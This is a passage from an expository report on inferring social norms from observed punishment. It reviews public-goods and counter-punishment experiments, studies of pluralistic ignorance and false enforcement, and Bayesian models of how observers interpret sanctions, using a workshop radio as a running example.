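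The avengers had to guess who had punished them, and high contributors were the obvious suspects because they were the most likely to punish people who gave little. A sanction record would show that someone punished a member who had contributed 20 tokens, but not that she was retaliating because she suspected him of punishing her in the previous round.

Revenge doesn't fully explain antisocial punishment. Participants in cities that later had more of it contributed less in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so they differed in some way from the start. Herrmann and colleagues list several other possible motives. Competitive people may want to finish ahead of everyone, and low contributors may resent those who make them look bad. Some punishers may have wanted a person who gave 10 tokens to give 20. People may also punish anyone who departs from what others do, in which case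 the punishments would reflect something like a rule after all.

The label "antisocial" is also broader than it sounds, because it depends on what the punisher contributed. Any punishment by a member who contributed nothing counts as antisocial, even if he thinks everyone should give all 20 tokens and his target gave only one. He would be a hypocrite, but he might still believe in a rule of contributing.

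Herrmann and colleagues tested whether social norms played a part by using World Values Survey data on how justified people in each country thought it was to evade tax, claim benefits fraudulently or avoid paying fares. In countries where people condemned these acts more strongly, participants punished low contributors more and high contributors less. This fits the idea that antisocial punishment accompanies a weak norm of cooperation rather than a strong norm against generosity.

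But the survey asked people for their own opinions, which this report calls personal normative beliefs, and not what they thought others would do or approve of. It also sampled whole countries, while each group in the experiment consisted of students in one city. The correlation makes a rule against generosity less plausible, but it does not show what the students in Athens or Muscat expected of one another.

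### When people punish those who punish

Herrmann's participants could only guess whom to retaliate against. But in many groups, people know who reprimanded them and can retaliate against that person, which economists call counter-punishment.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis 2004), the first draft of a study published in 2008, describes a game with three stages. First, each of four people decides how much of 20 units to contribute to a project. They then see the contributions and can punish one another. In the last stage, each person who was punished learns how many punishment points every other member assigned to her, and can pay to reduce the income of those who punished her, but not of anyone else.

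In the draft's comparison of groups whose members changed every round, contributions averaged 3.76 units when nobody could punish and 4.63 when people could both punish and counter-punish. In a control session with punishment but no counter-punishment, the average rose from 6.9 to 10.4. The first comparison had only 24 participants, and the control had 12.

*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008) reports that people who cooperated became less willing to punish free riders when free riders could punish them in return. Cooperation collapsed, and groups earned less than they did without punishment. About a quarter of all punishments provoked a counter-punishment, according to the summary in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*. That later study found no fall in cooperation when members of a lasting group kept the same identification numbers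 and could follow one another's behaviour over time, so the damage seems to depend on whether people can track who did what.

Counter-punishment can mislead an observer in two ways. Even if the members of the workshop all agree that one ought to be quiet, they may stop complaining about music because they expect an unpleasant reply. The newcomer then hears few reprimands for it and may conclude that nobody minds. When someone does complain and gets a sharp answer, the newcomer may take that as evidence of a rule against telling other people what to do.

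Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, give little evidence that people retaliate less when a punishment is justified. They compare punishers who targeted below-average contributors with those who targeted everyone else. The first group lost an average of 1.87 points per case to counter-punishment and the second lost 2.63, but the difference was not statistically significant.

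Their experiment, with 336 students in York, also gives rare evidence of punishers' motives. In some sessions, teams of three chatted for a minute before making each decision together, and two people independently coded the chats for motives. Teams that punished low contributors often expressed anger or enjoyment, and an emotional wish to hit back was the only coded motive that reliably predicted counter-punishment. But anger does not show whether someone was defending a norm, because on Bicchieri's account breaches of norms also provoke resentment.

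Like newcomers to a group, people who are sanctioned have to judge whether the punisher is enforcing a norm or acting on a personal motive, and they tend to assume a personal motive. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis (2020), in *Experimental evidence shows that negative motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, asked 111 people to imagine that they and another person each had 30 dollars and that they took 10 dollars from the other person. The other person then reduced their earnings by 20 dollars without gaining anything, which left both with 20. Of the respondents, 77% called this response biased or somewhat biased, even though it restored equality and followed an obvious provocation.

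In a related experiment with 96 students, people retaliated in 54.5% of cases when their punisher was also their victim, compared with 32.8% when the punisher was uninvolved. Each participant stated in advance how she would respond to every possible level of punishment, so the difference cannot have come from victims punishing more harshly. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis attribute it to the motives people suspect the punisher of having. A man who thinks his neighbour is reprimanding him out of a grudge is unlikely to learn from the reprimand that the workshop has a rule.

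### Whether retaliation has norms of its own

Someone who infers norms from sanctions could object that retaliation and norm enforcement are not really rival explanations. People usually retaliate only for harms they consider wrongs, and they learn from their group what counts as a wrong. Bicchieri's example of a norm of revenge illustrates this, since kin groups suspend the norm after an accidental death even though the family's loss is the same as after a deliberate killing.

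The Zurich results give some support to this objection. A player who defected took 12 tokens from each of the others, whether they had cooperated or defected. If the loss alone provoked people, defectors should have punished other defectors about as often as cooperators did. In the low-sanction condition, where punishing could not increase a player's lead, 2.2% of defectors punished other defectors, compared with 59.6% of cooperators. Losing 12 tokens seems to have mattered mainly to people who had cooperated. But players chose whether to cooperate, so the defectors may have punished less because they were more selfish and less willing to spend money on anyone.

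Counter-punishment also seems to follow a standard. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis cite earlier experiments in which people retaliated more often when the punishment was severe and when group members disagreed about what was right. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) found that even bystanders judged punishment by a norm and favoured retaliation against harsh punishment. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) write of a common understanding of when and how people should punish. So someone who answers a mild reprimand with a tirade may be breaking a rule that the rest of the group recognises.

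Retaliation is hard to separate cleanly from norm enforcement. A person can be angry because she was hurt and also be right that her group regards what was done to her as wrong. Her sanction is then both retaliation and evidence of a norm.

But if we accept this, the norm behind a sanction may differ from the one an observer would naturally infer. Suppose a member reprimands a man whose radio has ruined an hour of careful work. She may be relying on a shared rule against spoiling other people's work, and the group may have no rule about music. A newcomer who saw this and concluded "play no music aloud" would keep the radio off even while everyone was sweeping up and would have welcomed it. He might also run a noisy sander beside someone doing delicate work, thinking that only music was forbidden.

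The standard may not be shared either, since a personal conviction about what counts as a wrong can produce retaliation as readily as a social norm can. The earlier experiments on disagreement suggest that much counter-punishment happens because people have different ideas of what is right. Each side then punishes according to a rule it believes in, and a long exchange of sanctions would be evidence that the group had not settled on one rule.

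The objection also complicates the proposal to change people's expectations and see who still objects. In the workshop model, members who retaliate keep reprimanding people for music after everyone stops expecting quiet, but this holds only if their sense of having been wronged does not depend on those expectations. If a member learned that the others no longer thought anyone owed her an undisturbed hour, she might no longer feel wronged by the radio and stop complaining. Her silence would show that her reprimands had depended on a norm. To learn which norm, the newcomer would have to ask what members expect about music and, separately, what they think people owe to someone who is trying to concentrate.

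## Sanctions that come from a norm, with or without private approval

A member who enforces a norm relies on beliefs about what the rest of the group does and thinks. She can hold all these beliefs and still privately wish the rule did not exist.

### From a breach to a reprimand

When a man switches on a radio in the workshop, a norm of keeping quiet leads another member to reprimand him only if she notices, recognises that the rule covers the situation, and believes that enough of the others keep quiet and think people ought to. The rule might not cover the summer party, for example.

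These expectations can give her different reasons to speak. She may think the group is entitled to quiet, which makes a complaint legitimate. She may feel safe because she expects the others to take her side if the man argues. Or she may believe that the others want her to say something. Some groups even have a metanorm, a norm that obliges people to enforce another norm. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor’s Dilemma*, mention honour codes under which a student who fails to report a cheating classmate is also guilty.

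Her beliefs about other people's behaviour also matter. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019) argue in *Nudging with Care* that when people see many others misbehave, punishment can become ineffective or irrelevant, and normative expectations weaken. For example, a complaint about one radio would sound absurd if six others were already playing.

Bicchieri's definition of a norm does not require private approval. *The Grammar of Society* gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil but believe that enough people think they ought to. Each may take the other women's veils as a sign of religious conviction and conclude that she alone has doubts. Bicchieri and Dimant add that many Muslim women wear the veil proudly, while some in strict countries wear it only because the sanctions could be severe. Someone who saw only the veils could not tell why each woman wore hers.

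In the workshop model, a member can enforce a rule she dislikes. If she enjoys music, her weight on taste is negative, say −1. With a weight of 5 on the norm and the usual cost of 3, V is −1 + 5 − 3 = 1, so she reprimands people for playing music 73% of the time, as often as a member who hates it. If she stopped expecting anyone to be quiet, V would fall to −4 and the rate to about 2%, lower than the 5% rate at which she reprimands people for sweeping the floor.

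### Pluralistic ignorance

If most members are like her, the workshop is in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a rule and wrongly believe most others support it. Centola and colleagues quote Krech and Crutchfield's 1948 description of a situation where "no one believes, but everyone thinks that everyone believes". Each member knows she keeps quiet only to fit in, but assumes the others keep quiet because they support the rule.

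A study by Kitts (2003), which Centola and colleagues summarise, found that students in five vegetarian housing cooperatives overestimated support for dietary rules that members enforced in public and broke in private. Someone reading a list of reprimands from those kitchens would have correctly concluded that there was a rule about meat, but would have overestimated how many residents cared about it.

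People can also misjudge one another when nobody is enforcing anything. *The Rules We Live By* cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, model mathematically how people's mistakes about each other's views form and change in cultures with strict norms and in those with flexible ones. They use the model to explain why people often underestimate support for climate action and women's rights, and why change comes faster in some societies than in others.

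### Why people enforce rules they dislike

Someone might obey an unpopular rule because she expects trouble for breaking it. It is harder to explain why she would reprimand others, since that helps preserve a rule she would like to be rid of. Centola and colleagues suggest that she wants to look sincere. People who conform only to gain approval may worry that others can tell, and criticising someone who breaks the rule is an easy way to appear to believe in it.

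They explored this idea, which they call false enforcement, in a computer simulation of 1,000 agents. A few "true believers" always follow the rule. The rest are "disbelievers", who oppose it privately but can give in to pressure. In the main version, each agent sees only its eight nearest neighbours. The pressure on an agent, P, is the share of neighbours who are pressing others to comply minus the share who are pressing others to deviate. The agents then behave as follows:

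- A disbeliever complies if P > S, where S is the strength of its conviction and varies between 0 and 0.38.
- A disbeliever also presses others to comply if P > S + K, where K is the extra cost of enforcement, set at 0.125.
- A true believer, whose S is 1, presses others to comply if S × W > K, where W is the share of its neighbours who break the rule. Disbelievers who break the rule use the same formula to decide whether to press others to deviate, with W as the share of neighbours who comply.

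Suppose three of a disbeliever's eight neighbours are true believers who enforce the rule, and no neighbour enforces against it. P is then 3/8 (0.375). The disbeliever also enforces the rule if its S is below 0.25, as it is for about two thirds of disbelievers. This adds to the pressure on its other neighbours, some of whom give in and start enforcing the rule on their own neighbours.

At the start of each simulation, all agents acted on their own convictions and nobody enforced anything. Five true believers scattered at random among 995 disbelievers did not start a cascade. When the five were next to one another, they could set off a cascade of compliance and enforcement through the whole population. If every agent could see every other, a cascade began only when true believers made up about a third of the population. Centola and colleagues explain that agents who can see only a few others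 mistake strong local support for general support.

Once the rule had spread, the true believers stopped enforcing it. None of their neighbours were breaking it, so they had no reason to take on the burden of enforcement. In one run, everyone except the true believers was enforcing the rule by step 80. A record of who imposed sanctions in that population would list almost everyone who opposed the rule and nobody who had supported it from the start.

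In another version, disbelievers who had enforced the rule for long enough came to believe in it, and this destroyed the norm. The converts no longer needed to enforce the rule to prove that they believed in it, and their convictions were too weak for them to enforce it for its own sake. Pressure on the remaining disbelievers fell, and by step 600 two thirds of the population were breaking the rule. Approval rose as sanctions became rarer, so the number of sanctions was a poor guide to how many agents liked the rule.

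The simulation shows what would happen if people behaved like its agents, but real people may differ in some respects. The agents respond to pressure, not to beliefs about what others do or think, so they resemble only the people in Bicchieri's definition who care about possible sanctions. They also never confide in each other. In the vegetarian cooperatives, Kitts found that close local ties made people's perceptions more accurate, because residents admitted to their friends that they broke the rules.

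### Experiments on false enforcement

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested whether people punish dissent from a view they doubt. In their first experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two cups held the same wine, and the third held that wine mixed with vinegar. Before rating them, each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, all simulated by computer. All four rated the first cup highly and the identical second cup much lower, on average below the one with vinegar. After the student had rated the wines, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with them and gave the two identical wines the same rating.

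The students then graded the other tasters' ability, half of them publicly and half anonymously. Of the 51 students whose data were analysed, 27 had followed the majority and rated the second cup below the first. Among these conformists, those who graded in public marked the dissenter below the other tasters, while those who graded anonymously favoured the dissenter. Students who had not followed the majority did not mark the dissenter down in either condition.

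Some of the 27 may have sincerely tasted a difference. Eleven other students rated the second cup above the first, although the wines were identical and the majority had said the opposite. But a student who really agreed with the majority would have had reason to rate the dissenter lower anonymously too, so real agreement does not easily explain why conformists gave the dissenter lower ratings only in public.

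The second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a passage from a hoax article that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The researchers attributed it to an invented Harvard professor. Students gave it an average grade of 1.56 in private, where an A is 4, and 2.73 in public, after four simulated readers had praised it. Students who joined in the praise graded a lone critic lower than the other readers when their grades were public, but about the same when their grades were anonymous.

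In the third experiment, 45 students guessed what a person had privately thought of the same passage before praising it in a group. Their guesses averaged 7.73 out of 10 when the person had also given a critic a low mark for competence, and 6.31 when the person had given everyone the same mark. Enforcement made the praise look more sincere. It may not always have this effect. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point to accounts of audiences that readily suspect an enforcer of hiding something.

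The experiments also suggest that false enforcement has limits. In a pilot with 18 students, the majority praised wine with vinegar in it, and the students ignored them. Willer and colleagues infer that mild pressure may work only on people who are somewhat unsure of their own judgement. The students also risked nothing by giving a low grade, whereas a member who complains about a radio risks a quarrel. And an opinion about wine is not quite a rule about how people ought to behave, though the researchers argue that groups enforce both in much the same way.

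If something similar happens in the workshop, the newcomer would be right to infer a norm from the reprimands, but wrong to think that the members want it. He might keep his radio off for years, and even reprimand the next newcomer, although the other members would have liked some music.

A record of who else was present may help show whether a member privately approves of the rule she enforces. A member who enforces it only to look sincere has more reason to complain in front of the others than when she is alone with the man and his radio. This evidence is weak, because a sincere member may also prefer to complain when she has support.

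### Falsified and conditional preferences

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when people publicly express a preference they don't hold because they expect sanctions for expressing their real one. *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* (Ross and Wang, 2025) compares his account with Bicchieri's. Kuran distinguishes intrinsic utility, which comes from the outcome itself, reputational utility, which comes from how others react to what a person says, and expressive utility, which comes from saying what she really thinks. A music lover who scolds a man for playing a radio gains reputational utility but loses some expressive utility.

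A conditional preference can be sincere. The music lover may truly prefer to keep quiet as long as the others do and expect her to, and also wish that they would all drop the rule. She falsifies her preferences only if she pretends to support the rule. She can keep her own radio off without pretending, but if she indignantly reprimands someone for breaking the rule, she comes very close to it.

Ross and Wang also distinguish preference falsification from pluralistic ignorance, and they think later writers, including Bicchieri, have confused the two. In their view, falsification mainly involves normative expectations, because people hide what they want for fear of disapproval. Pluralistic ignorance, in its original sense, was mainly a mistake about what others do. For example, students who overestimate how much their classmates drink may never have formed a view about whether anyone ought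 to drink.

The distinction affects how a norm ends. Falsified support can collapse suddenly once people discover how many others were pretending, as Kuran argues happened to the communist regimes of Eastern Europe in the late 1980s. Students' beliefs about drinking, by contrast, have changed slowly and remain inaccurate. In an experiment reported in *‘Everybody’s doing it’*, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2025) found clear support for the view that uncertainty about other people's preferences sustains bad norms, over the view that such norms persist even when those preferences are known.

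Ross and Wang doubt that preferences are ever wholly private. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that people attribute preferences to one another, and to themselves, to make sense of observable behaviour. On this view, a "private" preference is one that a person expresses to some people and hides from others. The music lover might mock the rule at the pub and enforce it in the workshop. People at the pub would hear her real view, but a newcomer who listens only in the workshop would not.

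### What silence can mean

If everyone in the workshop complies with a norm, a newcomer will never hear a reprimand and might wrongly conclude that there is no norm. *The Rules We Live By* points out that foreigners often learn a prohibition, such as the one against staring at passers-by, only by breaking it. Artificial agents that learn from sanctions face the same difficulty when breaches are rare.

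Members may also stay silent because speaking up is too much trouble, especially if they expect retaliation. Or they may have objected out of the newcomer's sight, by taking the offender aside or complaining about him afterwards.

Counting the times music played would help to rule out full compliance. If it played 20 times without a reprimand, members are almost certainly not objecting at the baseline rate of 73%, which would produce such a run about 4 times in a trillion. But if a norm with a weight of 4 exists and the cost of speaking up has risen from 3 to 7, V is −3 and members object to music 5% of the time. That is also the rate in a workshop with no norm, no dislike of music, no harm from it and a cost of 3. In both workshops, the chance that music plays 20 times without a reprimand is about 38%.

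The few people who break a rule can go unpunished even when support for it is very strong, because almost everybody else follows it. In Centola and colleagues' simulation, a true believer with one rule-breaker among its eight neighbours does nothing, because the share of rule-breakers, 1/8, is not greater than the cost of 0.125.

### Four combinations of norm and approval

A group can have a norm whose rule its members privately approve of, or only the norm, or only the approval, or neither. Each combination can produce reprimands:

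| | Sanctions it can produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm, with private approval** | Sincere reprimands, which may become rare once nearly everyone complies | Members who think music is inconsiderate, and believe the others agree, object to a radio |
| **Norm, without private approval** | Reprimands from people who want to fit in or look sincere, mostly in front of others | Members who would all enjoy a radio object to one because each thinks the others want quiet |
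| **No norm, with private approval** | Reprimands from personal conviction, which continue even if nobody else follows the rule | An official who thinks bribery is wrong reproaches a colleague in an office where everyone takes bribes and nobody expects otherwise |
| **No norm, without private approval** | Reprimands from dislike, spite or retaliation | A member who has no objection to music in general scolds a man for playing it because he once borrowed her chisels |

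## How people read a norm from a punishment they observe

A newcomer who sees people reprimanded for noise would be justified in drawing no conclusion about a rule of quiet, since the reprimands could come from a rule, a taste or a grudge. But people usually do infer a rule. In experiments, most participants who learn only that others punish an act judge the act wrong. When a punishment has several possible explanations, people choose between them based on what they already believed about the act and the punisher.

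### What people conclude from punishment alone

Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2019), in *Crime Because Punishment?*, asked 270 adults to imagine a planet where aliens sometimes "blick" or "gomp" one another. One group learned only that the aliens punish blicking but not gomping. In this group, 90% judged blicking morally worse and 92% judged it more harmful, although they did not know what blicking was, who punished it or why.

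A second group learned instead that aliens who blick are generally disliked and aliens who gomp are not. Of these participants, 83% thought blicking was morally worse. They drew a moral conclusion from dislike almost as often as participants told about punishment did, even though dislike may reflect only a widely shared taste.

A third group compared an act that the aliens punish but do not dislike with one that they dislike but do not punish. Participants split almost evenly over which was morally worse (42% against 43%), but 65% thought the punished act was more harmful and 19% the disliked one. People seem to infer from punishment that somebody got hurt. That inference would not help the newcomer much, because if music harms the people at the benches, they could be reprimanding to retaliate as easily as to enforce a rule.

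The effect was smaller for familiar acts. Another 404 adults rated four illegal acts, such as carrying a switchblade or bringing firewood into a state park from another part of the country. Their average harmfulness rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 36 when they read that most places punish the act and 29 when they read that most places do not. The ratings did not differ reliably for taking home things that an employer plans to throw away. Bregant and colleagues suggest that participants already had their own ideas about many of these acts.

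People also seem to look for a message in a punishment. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which participants expected harmless punishments that communicated something to work as well as harmful ones. They also expected the target to learn more when it was easier to infer what the punisher meant. A reprimand can therefore teach somebody a rule without doing him much harm, provided he correctly guesses what the speaker means.

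### A model of the observer

In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) built a mathematical model of how people interpret punishments they observe. They begin with the campus protests of spring 2024, when universities suspended some of the protesting students. Some observers thought the suspensions were proportionate and concluded that the protests had broken the norms of campus behaviour. Others thought the suspensions were harsh and concluded that the universities' leaders were biased against the students' position.

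The model uses inverse planning. The observer assumes that people choose actions that serve their aims, then works backwards from an action to the aims and beliefs that probably led to it. Here the action is the choice of an authority, meaning someone with the power to punish, who can do nothing, punish mildly or punish harshly. The observer imagines the authority adding up three considerations for each possible response p:

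U_total(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α₀ × α_justice × U_justice(p) + α₁ × α_self × U_self(p)

Each U is a consequence of the response, and each weight α is a motive:

- U_self is what the response costs or gains the authority. Its weight, α_self, is the authority's selfishness and lies between 0 and 1.
- U_target is what the response does to the target. It is 0 for doing nothing and becomes more negative as the punishment gets harsher. Its weight, α_target, is the authority's bias and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An authority with a negative weight wants to hurt the target, and one with a positive weight wants to protect him.
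- U_justice is how well the punishment fits the wrongness of the act. Its weight, α_justice, is the authority's concern for justice and lies between 0 and 1.

The constants α₀ and α₁ put the three considerations on a common scale. The fit between punishment and act depends on how harsh the response is. With the signs arranged so that a and b are positive, the formula is:

harshness(p) = a × harm to the target − b × wrongness + h₀

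Harshness is 0 when the punishment is proportionate, negative when it is too lenient and positive when it is too severe. U_justice equals harshness when harshness is negative and −γ × harshness when it is positive, where the constant γ determines how much worse it is to punish too much than too little. U_justice is therefore highest when the punishment is proportionate.

The observer assumes that the authority usually, but not always, chooses the response with the highest total:

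P(p) ∝ exp(β × U_total(p))

The larger β is, the more reliably the authority chooses the best response. With only two responses, the choice rule becomes the formula for a reprimand in the workshop model, where V is β times the difference between the two responses' utilities.

The observer sees the response but does not know how wrong the act was or how much weight the authority gives to each consideration. Bayes' rule is used to estimate all four unknowns together:

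P(wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self) × P(wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the punishment given the authority's motives and how wrong the act was. The second is what the observer believed about these beforehand. A severe punishment is probable if the act was very wrong and the authority is just, but also if the authority wanted to hurt the target. When those two probabilities are similar, which explanation the observer favors depends on their earlier beliefs.

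### Opposite lessons from the same ban

A simplified version of the model shows how two reasonable people can come to disagree. Suppose the workshop hires a caretaker who can ignore a radio, warn its owner or ban him for a week. The caretaker bans a man for playing music, and two newcomers hear about it.

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that music is either seriously wrong (wrongness 1) or harmless (wrongness 0), and that the three responses cause harm of 0, 0.5 and 1. The caretaker is either fair, with a concern for justice of 1 and no bias, or biased, with a concern for justice of 0 and an α_target of −0.5. He gains and loses nothing himself. Let a, b, γ and α₀ be 1, h₀ be 0 and β be 4.

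A fair caretaker then imposes a ban 87% of the time if music is wrong and 2% of the time if it is harmless. A biased caretaker does so 67% of the time in either case. One newcomer trusts the caretaker but has no opinion about music. The other comes from a workshop where everybody plays music, and has no opinion about the caretaker. If each treats the two questions as independent at the start, Bayes' rule changes their beliefs as follows:

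| | Before any ban | After one ban | After four bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusting newcomer:** music is wrong | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| **Trusting newcomer:** the caretaker is fair | 90% | 86% | 93% |
| **Music-loving newcomer:** music is wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Music-loving newcomer:** the caretaker is fair | 50% | 13% | 22% |

After one ban, the trusting newcomer is nearly sure that music is wrong and the music lover is nearly sure that the caretaker is biased, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

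Further bans slowly convince the music lover that music is wrong, but only because a fair caretaker who thinks music is wrong bans people somewhat more often than a biased one does. If both banned people equally often, repeated bans would rule out only the possibility that the caretaker is fair and music is harmless. The trusting newcomer would end up 91% sure that music is wrong and the music lover 18% sure, and further bans would not change either figure.

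### What participants inferred

Radkani and colleagues tested the full model by giving people different prior beliefs and measuring what they concluded from the same punishments. In the first study, 358 adults in the United States read about six invented societies. In one, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's motives on seven-point scales, first without knowing what the authority had done and then after each of the three possible responses.

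Some scenarios began by describing the authority as either caring about justice or not particularly caring about it. Others began with information about how harmful and common the act was, and some included neither.

Overall, ratings of wrongness rose by 0.649 points more after a punishment than after inaction. When participants knew nothing about the act but had read that the authority cared about justice, the difference was 1.281 points. That difference was significantly smaller, by 0.586 points, when they had read that the authority did not particularly care about justice. Radkani and colleagues write that punishment failed to communicate wrongness in that case, but roughly half of the effect seems to have remained.

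Some people withhold judgement when they distrust the punisher. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe (2023) let 100 adults answer that they did not know how wrong an act was and that all values were equally likely. Participants gave this answer more often when the authority was not motivated by justice.

Participants who already knew how wrong the act was learned mainly about the authority. They rated an authority who punished a wrong act 2.2 points higher on concern for justice than one who did nothing, but rated an authority who punished a harmless act lower than one who did nothing. They also thought an authority who punished a harmless act was biased against the target, and one who ignored a wrong act was biased in the target's favour.

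The second study, with 535 participants, varied the relationship between the authority and the target. People learned more about how wrong the act was when an ally of the target punished him or a competitor did not, because both responses were unexpected. The effect was clearest when participants had no other information about the act or the authority. In the workshop, a reprimand from a man's best friend would be better evidence of a rule than one from someone who has long resented him.

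The third study, with 361 participants, varied whether punishing harmed or benefited the authority. Participants saw authorities who acted against their own interests as less selfish and more concerned with justice. But they also saw authorities as more selfish when their response was unjust, whether it harmed or benefited them, and the model did not predict this.

To test the model on new cases, Radkani and colleagues fitted its constants to the first study and used them to predict changes in belief in the other two. They compared it with simple linear regressions that predicted each belief separately, from the harm to the target alone or from that harm and the consequences for the authority. The correlations between predicted and actual changes were:

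| Belief about | Inverse planning | Harm to the target only | Harm and consequences for the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongness of the act** | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| **Concern for justice** | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Bias** | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| **Selfishness** | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

These regressions are a weak comparison because they leave out what people believed beforehand. In the first study, however, the model also did better than regressions that included the relevant prior belief. The correlations are for averages across participants, so they do not show that each person reasoned in the way the model describes. The participants were also reading about authorities in imaginary societies, and might judge a coworker of equal rank differently.

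### When more punishment does not bring agreement

Authorities may hope that people will come to agree about a rule if they see it enforced often enough. A fourth study tested this with three groups of 52 to 57 people. One group had read that daxing was harmful and wrong, and another that it was harmless. The third knew nothing about daxing but believed that the authority was just. Everyone then saw the authority harshly punish a different person for daxing on each of four days.

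The people who had trusted the authority ended up agreeing with those who had thought daxing was wrong from the start. Their average ratings of wrongness differed by only 0.05 points, and their ratings of the authority's concern for justice by 0.3. But the people who had thought daxing was harmless still rated it 2 points less wrong than those who had thought it harmful. These two groups also came to disagree about whether the authority cared about justice, with ratings 1.7 points apart, although neither had been told anything about that.

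Punishment never made participants think the act was morally better. Radkani and colleagues suggest that this would happen only if observers already believed that an authority might benefit from suppressing good behaviour.

People also hold different beliefs before they see a punishment. In the first study, participants completed a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures deference to authority and a desire to punish people who break norms. Before seeing any response from the authorities, participants who scored higher judged the acts more wrong and the authorities more just. These differences remained when an authority harshly punished an act that the scenario had described as somewhat wrong.

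Radkani and Saxe suspect that the initial beliefs of authorities and the people they punish may differ just as much. An authority tends to be confident that her motives are good, while the person she punishes tends to be confident that he did little wrong. If so, she may intend a severe punishment to show that the act was serious, but he may take it as proof that she is biased. This would fit the earlier finding that people suspect personal motives when someone they have harmed punishes them.

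### An opinion that the group does not share

The model has only one value for wrongness. In their version of the experiment, Radkani and Saxe asked participants how morally wrong the act is "in this society". Participants could answer with their own moral judgement or with a guess about what members of the society think. Neither answer is quite a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense, which is what members believe about one another's views.

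The scenarios also combined different kinds of information. In the 2023 study, some participants read that the act was very rare and seriously harmful, which was meant to make them think it wrong. Others read that it was common and harmless, which was meant to make them think it acceptable. Because frequency and harm changed together, the participants' ratings of wrongness cannot show which of the two mattered, or whether they thought the society had a rule.

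The model also has no term for an authority's sincere opinion that the group does not share. Suppose the caretaker honestly believes that music is wrong, but the members do not mind it. The music lover, who is sure that music is harmless, can attribute the ban only to bias, selfishness or a lack of concern for justice. The trusting newcomer concludes that music is wrong in the workshop, although she has learned only what the caretaker thinks.

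Her conclusion would be weaker if she separated the caretaker's opinion from the members'. Suppose she is 91% sure after the ban that the caretaker thinks music is wrong, and was 50% sure beforehand that the members think so. If she expects caretakers to agree with their members 80% of the time, she should now be about 75% sure that the members think music is wrong. If she thinks the caretaker's opinion is unrelated to theirs, she should still be 50% sure. She cannot learn from the ban how often caretakers and members agree.

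The opposite case, in which somebody punishes an act she does not object to, requires a motive that the 2025 model also lacks. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, had modelled punishers who care what an audience will think of them. Such a punisher adds another term to the utility of each action:

α_reputation × P(the audience forms the desired impression | action)

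To estimate that probability, the punisher imagines how an audience would interpret the action. But the imagined audience assumes that punishers care only about direct consequences, and never suspects that someone is punishing to make an impression. The wine tasters who marked down a dissenter only in public would therefore mislead this audience. Real audiences may be more suspicious, and an observer aware of this motive would also have to estimate how common it is.

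### Norms as shared constraints

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) comes closer to answering the newcomer's question because its model separates norms from individual desires. Each person has their own desire, and a norm, if it exists, can influence everyone in the situation. An observer can therefore explain a reprimand by a norm, the speaker's desire or both, and can combine evidence from several people to judge whether the norm exists.

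In the experiment, 200 adults in the United States considered two short stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy either objects or stays silent. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing somebody break it, but this estimate rose again if the onlooker objected.

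Tan and Ong compared several versions of the model with these judgements. The version in which norms affect both what people want and what they do fit best on average, with a correlation of 0.939 across the two stories. The littering story supports including a norm in the model, since the correlation fell from 0.934 to 0.772 without it. The tray story gives weaker support, because a version with desires and no norm matched the best overall version at 0.944, though two other versions with a norm reached 0.974 and 0.981. Before anyone in the stories had acted, many participants were already sure that the norms existed, so the experiment provides less evidence about how people learn an unfamiliar rule.

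The model also leaves out shared tastes, because the norm is the only thing in it that connects one person's desires with another's. If five members of the workshop objected to music because each disliked noise, an observer who followed the model would take their agreement as evidence of a norm. An observer who allowed for shared tastes would avoid this mistake, but would need some idea of how common such tastes are.

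## Asking people what they expect of one another

The newcomer could simply ask the members of the workshop what they expect of one another. Economists and philosophers have developed ways of asking that reward people for accurate answers. The answers can rule out a norm quite quickly, but they cannot confirm one by themselves, because people who share only a taste may have the same expectations.

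### Whose opinion to ask about

Surveys usually ask people for their own opinions. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, use women's employment to explain why these opinions are a poor measure of norms. In their model, a woman decides how many hours to work by weighing what she can buy, the time she has with her child and the approval of her peers. If women work less than men, we can't tell from the hours alone whether the reason is a norm against mothers working long hours, lower pay for women, or the higher value women place on time at home.

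Many surveys ask whether people agree that a pre-school child suffers when the mother is working. Görges and Nosenzo point out that widespread agreement may reflect only a shortage of good childcare, not a norm. East Germany had a dense network of daycare centres, and more than 90% of women there were in the labour force shortly before reunification, compared with at most 60% in West Germany. East and West Germans could therefore answer differently even if neither group condemned working mothers.

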